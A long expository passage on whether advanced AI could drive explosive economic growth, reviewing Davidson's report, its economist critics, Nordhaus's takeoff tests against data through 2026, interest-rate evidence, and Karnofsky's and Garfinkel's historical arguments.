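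A sum above 1 means that growth speeds up, though perhaps slowly. Consider an economy in which machines do everything, with no land and no automated research. Each year it produces output worth a third of its capital, saves a quarter of that output and loses 5% of its capital to wear. It grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year. To grow by 30% a year, it would need to become about 4.2 times as productive, which would take almost a century if technology improved by 1.5% a year. Faster technological progress would shorten this greatly. The economist Robin Hanson assumed in 2001 that computers would keep doubling in productivity every two years, and found that full automation could then raise growth from 4.3% to 45%. Davidson allowed a few decades between the arrival of AI robots and explosive growth, though he suspected the gap would be only years.

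### Partial automation

These formulas treat all work as a single input that machines can replace more or less easily. Davidson gave most weight to a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that divides the economy into many tasks, all essential. In his example, if machines make bread and cheese at almost no cost but a person still assembles the cheese sandwiches, sandwiches can be made only as fast as that person works. On this account, a century of automation did not raise the growth rate because the tasks not yet automated limited total output.

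In that model, automating a fixed set of tasks boosts growth temporarily. Lasting faster growth requires automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth can keep accelerating if that fraction rises, for example if the automated share of all tasks goes from 0 to 50%, 80% and 95% in successive years, though technology also has to keep improving. If some tasks always need a person, the acceleration may last for some time before it ends. For example, human care might eventually absorb most spending, but while it is still a small part of the economy, rapid growth in everything else could raise total output quickly.

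Davidson concluded that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the introduction of new technology. The AI would not have to replace workers perfectly. He acknowledged that a drawback of the task model is its assumption that displaced workers move immediately to the remaining tasks.

### The probabilities

In the report's conclusion, Davidson gives lower bounds of 30% for the probability that AI advanced enough for explosive growth arrives in time this century, and one third for the probability that explosive growth follows if it does. Together these imply a probability of more than 10% that AI drives explosive growth this century. An appendix gives his central estimates, which are much higher, and sets a stricter test, under which income per person, not just total output, must grow by more than 30%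 a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100.

| Growth of world income per person | Probability |
|---|---|
| Over 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Over 5% a year for more than 20 years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Between 1.5% and 5%, as in recent decades | about 25% |
| Below 1.5% | about 40% |

Davidson rounded the figures, so they add up to slightly more than 100%. Slowing growth was the most likely single outcome. In his shorter summary he put this more cautiously, giving at least a 25% chance that growth slows by 2100 until the world economy doubles only about every 50 years.

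Later papers have misquoted these figures, which are easy to confuse because 30% is the growth rate that defines explosive growth, the lower bound for AI arriving in time, and the appendix's overall probability.

Davidson gave about a 45% chance that by 2080 there would be a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. That figure is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on Cotra's forecast and the rest on surveys of AI researchers and his own earlier estimate from historical analogies. He gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it, or 60% for both together. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without advanced AI brings the total close to his overall estimate of 30%. He warned that on another day he might have said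 15% or 60%.

Economists gave far lower chances. In a 2018 survey by Peter Christensen and colleagues, experts on average forecast that income per person would grow 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 6%. Davidson pointed out that the survey had not mentioned AI or the long history of acceleration, and that the experts rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10. Even so, he considered their forecasts the most compelling evidence for the standard view.

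The least supported number is the 75% probability of no unforeseen bottleneck, since Davidson said he had done very little research on the question. His reviewers also commented on it more than on any other number.

### Jones on bottlenecks

Open Philanthropy asked outside economists to review the report, including Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the task model. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Jones praised the report's clarity but thought 30% growth very unlikely.

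He first objected to the historical argument that growth has already risen tenfold and could do so again. The ratio depends on a guess about ancient growth. If growth was once 0.03% a year, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He thought history reliably shows only an increase of about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that he should rely less on the ratio, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth and would have been wrong.

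Jones then argued that growth of 30% a year would make people roughly 700 times richer in 25 years (Jones rounded this to 1,000), whereas American incomes today are about 100 times the level needed to survive. Moving from horses to aircraft required airports, new supply chains and new skills, and 30% growth would require a change many times larger in much less time. The owners of old equipment and the workers with old skills would also try to block it. Davidson replied to the political objection that if a single region allowed full automation, it would grow so fast that others would copy it or fall far behind.

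Davidson tried to show that incomes could rise enormously without new infrastructure. Some people already consume over $1 million worth of goods and services a year, against a world average income of about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would multiply average income by a hundred, which takes 18 years at 30% annual growth. Jones replied that this was a different argument, about poor countries catching up. Most countries fail to use existing technology, largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and the report did not explain how AI would fix those problems.

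Jones's central objection was that "bottlenecks are where the action is." In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Yet farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent, because food became cheap. The cost of computation has fallen even faster, yet overall productivity growth has if anything slowed. More self-driving cars would not get anyone across town sooner, and might make traffic worse. Faster travel would require new kinds of vehicle, and developing them would require experiments that take time. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, someone would still have to build it. Jones also saw no sign in 2021 that machine learning was close to general cognitive ability. Progress since then has badly weakened that point, but equipment such as a collider would still take as long to build.

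The two then disagreed over a number. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50%, while Davidson got a fourfold increase. The gap comes from how easily one task can stand in for another, which is what the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures. If AI takes over a fraction f of equally important tasks, and workers stay where they are, then

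output is multiplied by 1 / (1 − f)^(σ/(1−σ))

Davidson used a σ of 2/3, which makes the exponent 2 and the result 1/0.5² = 4. The same formula would give Jones's figure only if σ were about 0.37.

At 30% a year, a fourfold increase takes a little over five years and a 50% increase about a year and a half. Neither would meet the appendix's test of ten years, which requires output to grow almost 14-fold. To produce that much growth, AI would have to take over about 73% of tasks with Davidson's σ and about 99% with Jones's. Jones conceded that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than growth that continued at that rate. Davidson granted that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI were confined to services that need no new infrastructure, but thought AI might by then have moved on to something people valued more, such as much longer lives.

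### Korinek on what GWP leaves out

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, the economist Anton Korinek questioned whether GWP is the right measure. It counts the goods people consume and the capital that produces them, but excludes most of what AI systems would use, such as electricity and server maintenance, as intermediate costs. He imagined two islands that trade, one inhabited by people who sell oil and the other by AI systems that sell services. The AI economy almost doubles every year, while human GDP rises only modestly because the services are a small part of what people buy and the price of energy keeps going up. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios. If he is right, AI could transform the world while GWP grows at its usual pace, and the forecast of explosive growth would fail even though its premise about AI was correct. In his exchange with Jones, Davidson took up the idea and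 suggested that an economy that included consumption by AI systems could grow by 30% a year for longer than the human one. Korinek has since tried to measure such an economy with Patrick McKelvey, and they report growth of over 2,000%. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of their work, treats these figures as a measure of capacity, not of ordinary GDP.

Korinek's other main criticism was that the draft asked whether labour was accumulable, when it should have asked whether all the accumulable inputs together had increasing returns. Davidson rewrote the argument in those terms. Korinek also gave more weight than Davidson to the possibility that several unrelated processes had produced the historical pattern by chance, in which case no model fitted to it would reveal much about the future.

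Korinek thought the models were most useful for showing what to watch. If AI is going to replace labour, technology should slowly become a better substitute for workers, and this should appear in economic statistics before growth takes off. In 2021 he saw no clearly detectable sign of this.

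## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Nordhaus had already done much of what Korinek recommended. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) used a growth model to work out which statistics should change before growth accelerates, then looked for those changes in American data. He used "singularity" to mean growth above 20% a year, below Davidson's threshold of 30%.

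### Why a takeoff should give warning

Nordhaus's model economy has two inputs. Labour grows slowly, while "information capital", meaning computers and software, improves quickly. Output growth is an average of what the two contribute, weighted by the share of national income that goes to each:

output growth = capital's share × (improvement in capital + growth of its stock) + labour's share × growth of labour

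For growth to accelerate sharply, capital's share of income has to rise a long way. If the number of workers is constant and machines improve by 2% a year, growth settles at 1.3% a year with capital's share at 40%, 8% with it at 80%, and 38% with it at 95%.

Whether it rises depends on the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, businesses still need people to work with the machines. Computing becomes so cheap that it takes a shrinking share of income, and growth falls towards the growth rate of labour. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses keep moving work to machines and capital's share of income approaches 100%. Since machines also help to make machines, growth then accelerates without limit. In one simulation, Nordhaus held labour constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years.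 By year 80, wages were rising by 200% a year, although workers received a vanishing share of income.

Growth could also speed up if consumers spent a growing share of their money on the products that are improving fastest. Nordhaus checked this with 89 categories of American consumption going back to 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little spending share, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six information-technology categories, such as internet services and telephones, gained share as their prices fell, but the statistical pattern within that group was inconsistent. Even a strong shift toward the fastest-improving products would only raise growth to the rate of the fastest sector, so he put more weight on production.

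### The tests and Davidson's use of them

Nordhaus (2017), a draft with the same title, has six tests on the production side. The published paper has seven, including tests of real wages and the price of capital goods. The table covers both versions and includes total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

| Sign to expect before a takeoff | Why theory expects it | Result, with data to about 2014 |
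|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Otherwise labour holds growth back | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Capital contributes more to growth each year | Negative: total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Machines do more of the work | Positive: up by almost half a point a year since 2000 |
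| Capital growing ever faster than output | Information capital piles up quickly | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | The improving kind of capital displaces the rest | Positive, but more than 100 years from dominance |
| Rising productivity growth outside the technology industries | Gains that statistics miss in computing should appear where firms use computers | Negative |
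| Ever faster falls in the price of capital goods | Better technology makes machines cheap | Negative |
| Rising growth of real wages | Each worker has more and better machines | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached 80%. Nordhaus extended the trend since 2000 and found that the share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.

Davidson counted five of the seven published tests as negative and two as pointing to a takeoff around 2100. As a result, he lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but he barely changed it for the second half of the century because he did not know how early such signs would appear. He expected broad economic statistics to give more warning than GDP, information technology data to give still more, and machine learning data to give the most.

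Machine learning was therefore his possible exception. It was already earning money in search, advertising and translation, and he cited a market forecast that the deep-learning business would grow by 42% a year between 2017 and 2023. Many small industries grow that fast for a while without ever affecting the economy's total output, but Davidson took this one more seriously because it might eventually automate a large part of mental work.

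### Productivity and pay since 2019

American productivity growth has recovered since Nordhaus's data ended, but only to its long-run average. Output per hour outside farming grew by 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.1% since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In manufacturing, where robots might be expected to raise productivity first, output per hour grew by 0.5% a year.

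U.S. productivity growth picked up in 2023 and averaged 2.7% a year from then to the third quarter of 2025, according to Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. It has since slowed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a gain of 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter, by the first estimate in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but the rates in the two quarters before were 0.8% and 1.4%. GDP growth also varies from quarter to quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows an annual rate of 4.3%, after 2.2% in the second quarter.

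Nordhaus's own test uses total factor productivity, which is published more slowly. While capital per hour of work is rising, total factor productivity must grow more slowly than output per hour, so output per hour's growth of 2.1% a year is in effect a ceiling. The official estimate for 2024 was a little over 1%, close to the average he found for 2000 to 2014, so his test is still negative.

AI may not have caused the recovery either. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026). Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, interpreted output growing faster than hours as a structural shift. It listed greater efficiency, better matching of workers to jobs, and early effects of AI as possible causes.

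The wage test has, if anything, become more negative. Hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices fell by 0.1% in the year to mid-2026, while output per hour rose by 2.2%.

### The share of income going to capital

Capital's share of income has risen, as the theory predicts. In the last quarter of 1960, workers received 66.2% of the income of American nonfarm businesses, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. In the second quarter of 2026 their share was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

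These are records, but they hardly change Nordhaus's date. If labour's share is 52.8%, the non-labour share is 47.2%, and at his trend of 0.47 points a year it would reach 80% in about 2096. The trend has also slowed. Labour's share has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so it has fallen by at most about a quarter of a point a year since then. At that rate, the non-labour share would take more than a century to reach 80%. To get there by 2040, it would have to rise by more than two points a year.

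Labour's share fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8% in the second, but the drop does not look like a result of automation. The share fell because prices rose faster than pay. Labour's share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price, and in the second quarter that cost rose at an annual rate of 1.2% while business prices rose at 7.4%. Productivity growth was an unremarkable 1.4%. In Nordhaus's model, by contrast, workers' share shrinks because machines add so much output, and wages soar at the same time.

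Profits took much of the difference. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reported that they grew 23% in the year to the third quarter, against 6% for GDP before adjusting for inflation. Economists disagree about how much of the longer decline in labor's share came from weaker bargaining power, automation, and changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), long before AI could have affected it.

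However, the slow past trend would be a poor guide to the next decade, because better AI would itself raise the elasticity of substitution, σ, by making machines a closer substitute for people. In the standard formula behind Nordhaus's simulation, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Raising capital's share from 47% to 80% multiplies that ratio by about 4.5. If σ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2 and effective capital per worker has to grow about 1,800-fold, which takes some 66 years at 12% a year. If σ is 2, a 20-fold increase is enough, which takes 26 years.

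### Computing equipment

Nordhaus estimated that the price of computing fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Hardware has improved more slowly in recent years. In 2022, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips, the kind used for AI, doubles about every two and a half years, so the price falls by about 24% a year. A takeoff should make prices fall ever faster, so this test remains negative for hardware.

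Quantities look more promising. In 2025 the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of American GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year. Much of the equipment was imported, so the net contribution was smaller. Spending on AI data centres has pushed the share of information capital in the direction Nordhaus was looking for, and AI has had a clearer effect on this test than on his other production-side tests.

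Information capital is still far from dominating the capital stock, because computers wear out or go out of date quickly. If it loses 30% of its value each year, steady investment of 4% of GDP supports a stock worth only about 13% of GDP. All private buildings, machines and software in the United States are worth between two and three times GDP, so information capital's share would settle at around a twentieth. It could dominate the stock only if investment in it rose many times over and stayed at that level.

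### AI company revenue

Machine learning was a small and scattered business when Davidson named it as a possible early sign, but some companies now earn all their income from selling AI. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and about $13 billion in 2025, three and a half times as much. This is explosive growth, and much faster than the 42% a year in Davidson's market forecast.

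It is also growth from a tiny base. A reasonable round figure for the combined sales of AI model developers in late 2026 is $150 billion a year, about an eighth of 1% of world output, which is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates. If those sales tripled over the past year, they added less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth, even before subtracting any spending they replaced.

The table shows how large AI sales would have to become to noticeably affect the world total. It assumes that the rest of the world economy keeps growing by 3% a year and, generously, that every dollar of AI sales is additional output.

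| Yearly growth of AI sales | Share of world output at which world growth reaches 4% | Years to reach it | Share at which world growth reaches 30% | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 2.6% | 9 to 10 | 69% | 23 |
| 100% (doubling) | 1.0% | 3 | 28% | 9 |
| 200% (tripling) | 0.5% | 1 | 14% | 4 to 5 |

If AI sales tripled every year, explosive growth would arrive by about 2031, well within the period in which Davidson thought it unlikely. But sales would have to reach roughly $20 trillion a year, about two-thirds of current US GDP, while still tripling, and no industry near that size has ever grown so fast. A tripling industry that made up a third of 1% of world output would still be hard to see in the world total.

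The sales figures show how buyers respond to falling prices. In Nordhaus's account, information takes over the economy only if the quantity people buy rises faster than its price falls, a condition called the "substitution test". Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of language-model performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Revenue rose, so quantities must have grown faster than prices fell. AI has passed the test so far, but it could fail later if buyers come to want little more AI as the price falls. That happened with food, which is why farming shrank to a small part of the economy in Jones's example.

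AI revenue can overstate or understate AI's contribution to output. When a law firm buys an AI service, the purchase counts as a cost, and GDP rises only if the firm produces more or better work for its clients. If AI does a $100 job for $1, revenue is 1% of the value of the work. Revenue could also grow much faster than GDP in Korinek's scenario, where a separate AI economy expands quickly while human GDP barely changes.

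### What interest rates imply

Nordhaus's tests use past economic data. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) instead examined investors' expectations in *AGI and the EMH*. They used "transformative AI" more broadly than Cotra did, to include AI that wipes out humanity as well as AI that speeds up growth. They argued that either prospect should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation).

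The reason is that people prefer to spread their spending over time. Someone who expects to be 50 times richer in 30 years has little reason to save today and good reason to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save either. With fewer people willing to lend and more wanting to borrow, the interest rate has to rise until the two sides balance. In the simplest version of the theory:

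real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

With impatience of 1% a year and growth of 2%, the rate is about 3%. With growth of 30%, it is about 31%.

Chow and colleagues found that real rates on 30- to 50-year government bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. Some economists had doubted that growth expectations affect real rates at all, so in a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues measured real rates using surveys of inflation expectations in many countries and found that higher expected growth raised long-term real rates.

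The test is weaker than it seems, because investors can think explosive growth has a modest probability without moving the interest rate much. Take a bond that pays out in 30 years. Without a boom, consumption grows by 2% a year. In a boom, it grows by 2% a year for 15 years and by 30% a year for the next 15, so people end up almost 70 times richer and the bond's payout is nearly worthless to them. The bond's price today therefore falls by a percentage about equal to the probability of the boom. Spread over 30 years, that is a small change in the yearly rate.

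| Probability investors give to the boom | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 16.3% |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect a boom, but they reveal little about whether investors give it a 2% or a 15% chance. Davidson's overall estimate was about 30% by 2100, with much of that probability after mid-century, so it would barely affect the yield on a 30-year bond.

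The real yield on 30-year American government bonds rose from about −0.4% at the end of 2021 to about 1.5% in January 2023, when Chow and colleagues first published their argument, and about 2.6% at the end of 2025. If AI were the only cause of the rise since January 2023, the table would put the implied probability of a boom at a little under 30%. But there were almost certainly other causes. The yield was already near 2% in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, because the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation. Large government deficits add to the supply of bonds, and central banks have been reducing the stock they bought during the pandemic. Borrowing to build data centres also pushes rates up, whether or not the investment ever pays off. Slow-moving forces, such as ageing populations saving more for retirement, push rates down.

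Critics have also disputed the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that the effect depends on the kind of growth. More of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable, but new and better goods can make it more valuable. If AI brings treatments that nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford them, and rates could fall. It is also doubtful that extinction risk would raise rates, because borrowing heavily on the chance that the world ends is a bad plan if there is a fair chance that it won't and the debt will still be owed.

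A third argument makes low interest rates more surprising. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI, in proportion to their wealth when it arrives. Households therefore compete to build wealth before then, accepting lower returns on productive capital in exchange for a larger share of that income. With common forecasts of AI's arrival, one-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, against about 3% without the competition. Actual rates have been far lower. Either investors do not share those forecasts, or they do not expect wealth to buy control of AI in this way, or the model is wrong.

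Nordhaus wrote in his 2017 draft that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. This is hard to reconcile with his own equations, in which output per unit of capital rises without limit, so the return on capital should rise with it. Chow and colleagues' theory is more consistent on this point.

### Mismeasurement and slow adoption

Errors in the productivity statistics are large enough to hide an early effect of AI, such as an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025, and left output unchanged. Together with a strong final quarter, this raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. By September the estimate had fallen to 2.1%.

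A larger worry is that the statistics miss output. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that they failed to count. Nordhaus agreed that the statistics understate some improvements, most clearly in mobile phones, but he thought the error was limited. Even if they understate the quality of the software a bank buys, the bank still serves more customers with the same staff, so the gain appears in its own productivity. He looked for such gains outside the technology industries and found no broad rise. Most AI revenue comes from services whose benefits could show up this way, so a large hidden effect would have to come from what consumers use directly. If a billion people each got $200 a year of free AI services that the statistics missed, the total would be $200 billion, or a sixth of 1% of world output. Even if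 the statistics missed a percentage point of productivity growth each year, American growth would be about 3%, far from a takeoff.

Slow adoption could hide more, since it delays the effect itself. Davidson cited work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argued in 2017 that the economic effects of a new technology can trail its potential by decades because businesses have to reorganise around it. Lags of that length would explain why highly capable AI has had so little visible effect on productivity. They would also delay explosive growth, which needs machines at work throughout the economy. Davidson's forecast for the second half of the century could therefore still hold, but any forecast for the 2030s would be less plausible. The lags would not apply if AI did the reorganising itself. A firm staffed largely by AI systems would have few habits to unlearn, and rapid growth among such firms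 would show up in company revenue before it showed up in any of Nordhaus's national statistics.

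## Karnofsky's "most important century" series

In his version of the growth argument, published on his blog in 2021, Holden Karnofsky argued that steady growth of a few per cent a year is unusual. He said that it began only a couple of centuries ago and must end some day, so nobody should treat it as the safe forecast for the rest of this century. His argument does not depend on productivity statistics or bond yields.

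Most of the growth research Karnofsky used came from his own organisation, Open Philanthropy. He took the long-run trend from Roodman's curve and explained it with the ideas feedback loop from Davidson's report, which he had prompted, according to its acknowledgements. He thought a kind of AI he called PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", could restart the loop. In his Cold Takes summary of the series, he wrote that standard growth models imply an "economic singularity" from any technology that fully automates innovation. That is stronger than Davidson's result, in which automating research alone was not enough. Karnofsky was more careful in a footnote to *A note on historical economic growth*, also on Cold Takes. He wrote that most models require automating both research and production, but that he thought automating research alone would be enough.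 Like Davidson, he needed the further assumption that automated researchers would soon automate everything else.

### The arithmetic of "This Can't Go On"

In *This Can't Go On* (August 2021), Karnofsky worked out how long growth of 2% a year could last. He chose 2% because it is roughly the growth rate of the richest countries, and a higher rate would have made his point easier to make.

An economy growing 2% a year doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200 times its original size, or about 3 × 10^70. To estimate the number of atoms in the galaxy, Karnofsky took the highest mass estimate he could find, 4.5 trillion Suns, and assumed it was all hydrogen, the lightest atom. That gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

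The arithmetic is right, and the assumptions are generous. Most of the galaxy's mass is probably dark matter, which is not made of atoms, and a ship travelling at the speed of light for 8,200 years would get less than a third of the way to the galaxy's centre. These corrections matter much less than the growth rate. At 2% growth, a hundredfold cut in the number of atoms brings the limit forward by only about 230 years.

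| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time until output is 3 × 10^70 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 8,200 years |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 5,500 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 620 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 235 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 20 years |

Robin Hanson made an earlier version of this calculation. He assumed that the economy doubles every 15 years and found that 10,000 years of such growth would multiply it by 10^200. Vinding quoted Hanson's version in *The future of growth*, where he expects future growth to be close to zero, so the same limit can be used to support a forecast of stagnation as well as one of explosive growth.

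Some readers objected that economic value need not use up matter. A better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepted that this was possible and tried to show how strange it would be. Suppose that one second of someone's life could be worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy were a person living a whole year of such seconds. By his figures, 2% growth would reach that level of value in 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still. (He put the number of seconds in a year at 3 × 10^8, ten times too many, but the correction moves the date by only 116 years.)

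He added that he had never meant the argument as "a mathematical proof". It also rests on his stated assumption that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people really value. Official statistics do not measure that. They link each year's prices to the next year's, so a total built up over thousands of years compares goods that no buyer ever had to choose between. Measured GDP could perhaps keep rising for a very long time without anyone's life becoming unimaginably good. The argument against 8,200 more years of growth is therefore strong for anything physical and somewhat weaker for GDP.

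### What the limit implies for this century

From the limit, Karnofsky concluded that growth must eventually stagnate, collapse, or speed up until it reaches the limit sooner. He also concluded that this is one of the roughly 80 fastest-growing centuries there will ever be, since growth at today's rate can last at most 82 more. (Centuries of decline in between would allow more.)

None of this makes acceleration likely before 2100. If the present growth rate were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one, in any of the three possible ways, would be a little over 1%. But the limit does provide an answer to people who regard steady growth as natural and want extraordinary evidence for any departure from it. Karnofsky wanted that answer so that his case for AI would get a fair hearing, but he still had to make that case.

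Growth since 2021 has brought the economy only slightly closer to the limit. Five years of 3% growth expand the economy as much as seven and a half years of 2% growth, so they account for seven and a half of the 8,200 years.

They bear slightly more on the claim that an explosion this century is plausible. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that he thought it "more than 50-50" that this century would produce AI able to do all the key tasks in science and technology. He had also put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. If 3 percentage points of his 50% were for the years through 2026, reaching the end of 2026 without such AI would lower the 50% to 47/97, or about 48%. Ordinary growth gives little reason to lower it further, because he never forecast fast growth for the early 2020s. The abilities AI systems have gained in those years are much better evidence.

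Karnofsky's statement in the post that an explosion "would arguably be right on trend" has held up less well. He also compared humanity to passengers on a plane that is speeding down a runway and still accelerating, but world growth has been slower since the 1970s than it was in the 1960s. Karnofsky accepted Davidson's explanation of why the trend broke, so on his own account an explosion would be a return to an old trend, and would require AI to restart the feedback loop behind it.

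### Garfinkel's objection

Before Karnofsky began his series, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had examined whether there was a long trend at all. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), he tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century, and found very little support for it. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration.

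His main complaint was about the ancient figures. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman had acknowledged the problem in his post for Open Philanthropy, quoting McEvedy and Jones, whose atlas he used, as saying that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

A rough calculation shows how sensitive the growth trend is to these estimates. The atlas puts world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed down.

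Garfinkel also fitted a formula like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700. The exponent that measures acceleration came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, where 0 means steady exponential growth and 1 means a growth rate proportional to size. He put little weight on this result because the data were bad. He also had doubts that didn't depend on the data. He thought it natural that each kind of society would have its own range of growth rates, because foragers who keep moving cannot build up much capital, and farmers before coal depended on plants for nearly all their energy.

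Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Garfinkel in the comments. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but thought that discarding them removed one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration without adding any against it. He also argued that a model with three eras of steady growth has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it should have to fit much better, but that it fits the data after 1500 terribly. Garfinkel answered that a transition might easily take a few hundred years, and that crops from the Americas had given the Old World a one-off boost in the centuries after 1500.

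Garfinkel and Christiano ended closer to agreement than they began. Garfinkel thought the two stories were about equally plausible. Christiano summed up what history implies about the future as "maybe, maybe not", but he still considered this an important correction for anyone who assumes the next century will look like the last.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered Garfinkel in July 2021, early in the series. He wrote on Cold Takes that the past data were "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, but he was far from confident of this. If better data ruled out acceleration, Roodman's projection would no longer stand, and Karnofsky would need another.

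Karnofsky drew on a model Hanson published in 2000, which treated history as a sequence of "growth modes": foraging, farming and industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that if the pattern held once more, the world could move within a century to a mode in which the economy doubles every two weeks or less. Even if the new mode doubled the economy only every two years, 20 doublings would take just 40 years. Karnofsky therefore expected explosive growth to remain a serious possibility whichever account of history was right, though he thought his arguments would be "some amount weaker" if history was a series of steps.

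The reply supports Karnofsky's modest conclusion that a third jump in growth is not absurd if growth has already jumped twice. As a forecast, it is much weaker than Roodman's, because it extrapolates from two transitions, and Karnofsky conceded that there is no strong reason to expect a third to resemble them. Christiano pointed out that the slow growth of recent decades is unexpected under both Hanson's model and Roodman's curve.

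Karnofsky's theoretical argument does not depend on the historical record. Models in which AI replaces researchers and workers predict explosive growth whether or not a similar feedback loop operated in ancient Mesopotamia. But if it did not, he would lose the evidence that such a loop has ever driven growth in the real world.

### New estimates of early growth

The best new evidence concerns England. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, which are among the best-recorded numbers for the period. Their method starts from the fact that land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last:

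real wage = (1 − α) × productivity × (land / workers)^α

The exponent α measures how quickly wages fall as the population grows. The Black Death is a natural experiment for estimating α, because it killed a large part of the workforce but left land and technology unchanged. Given α, any change in wages that population does not explain must come from productivity.

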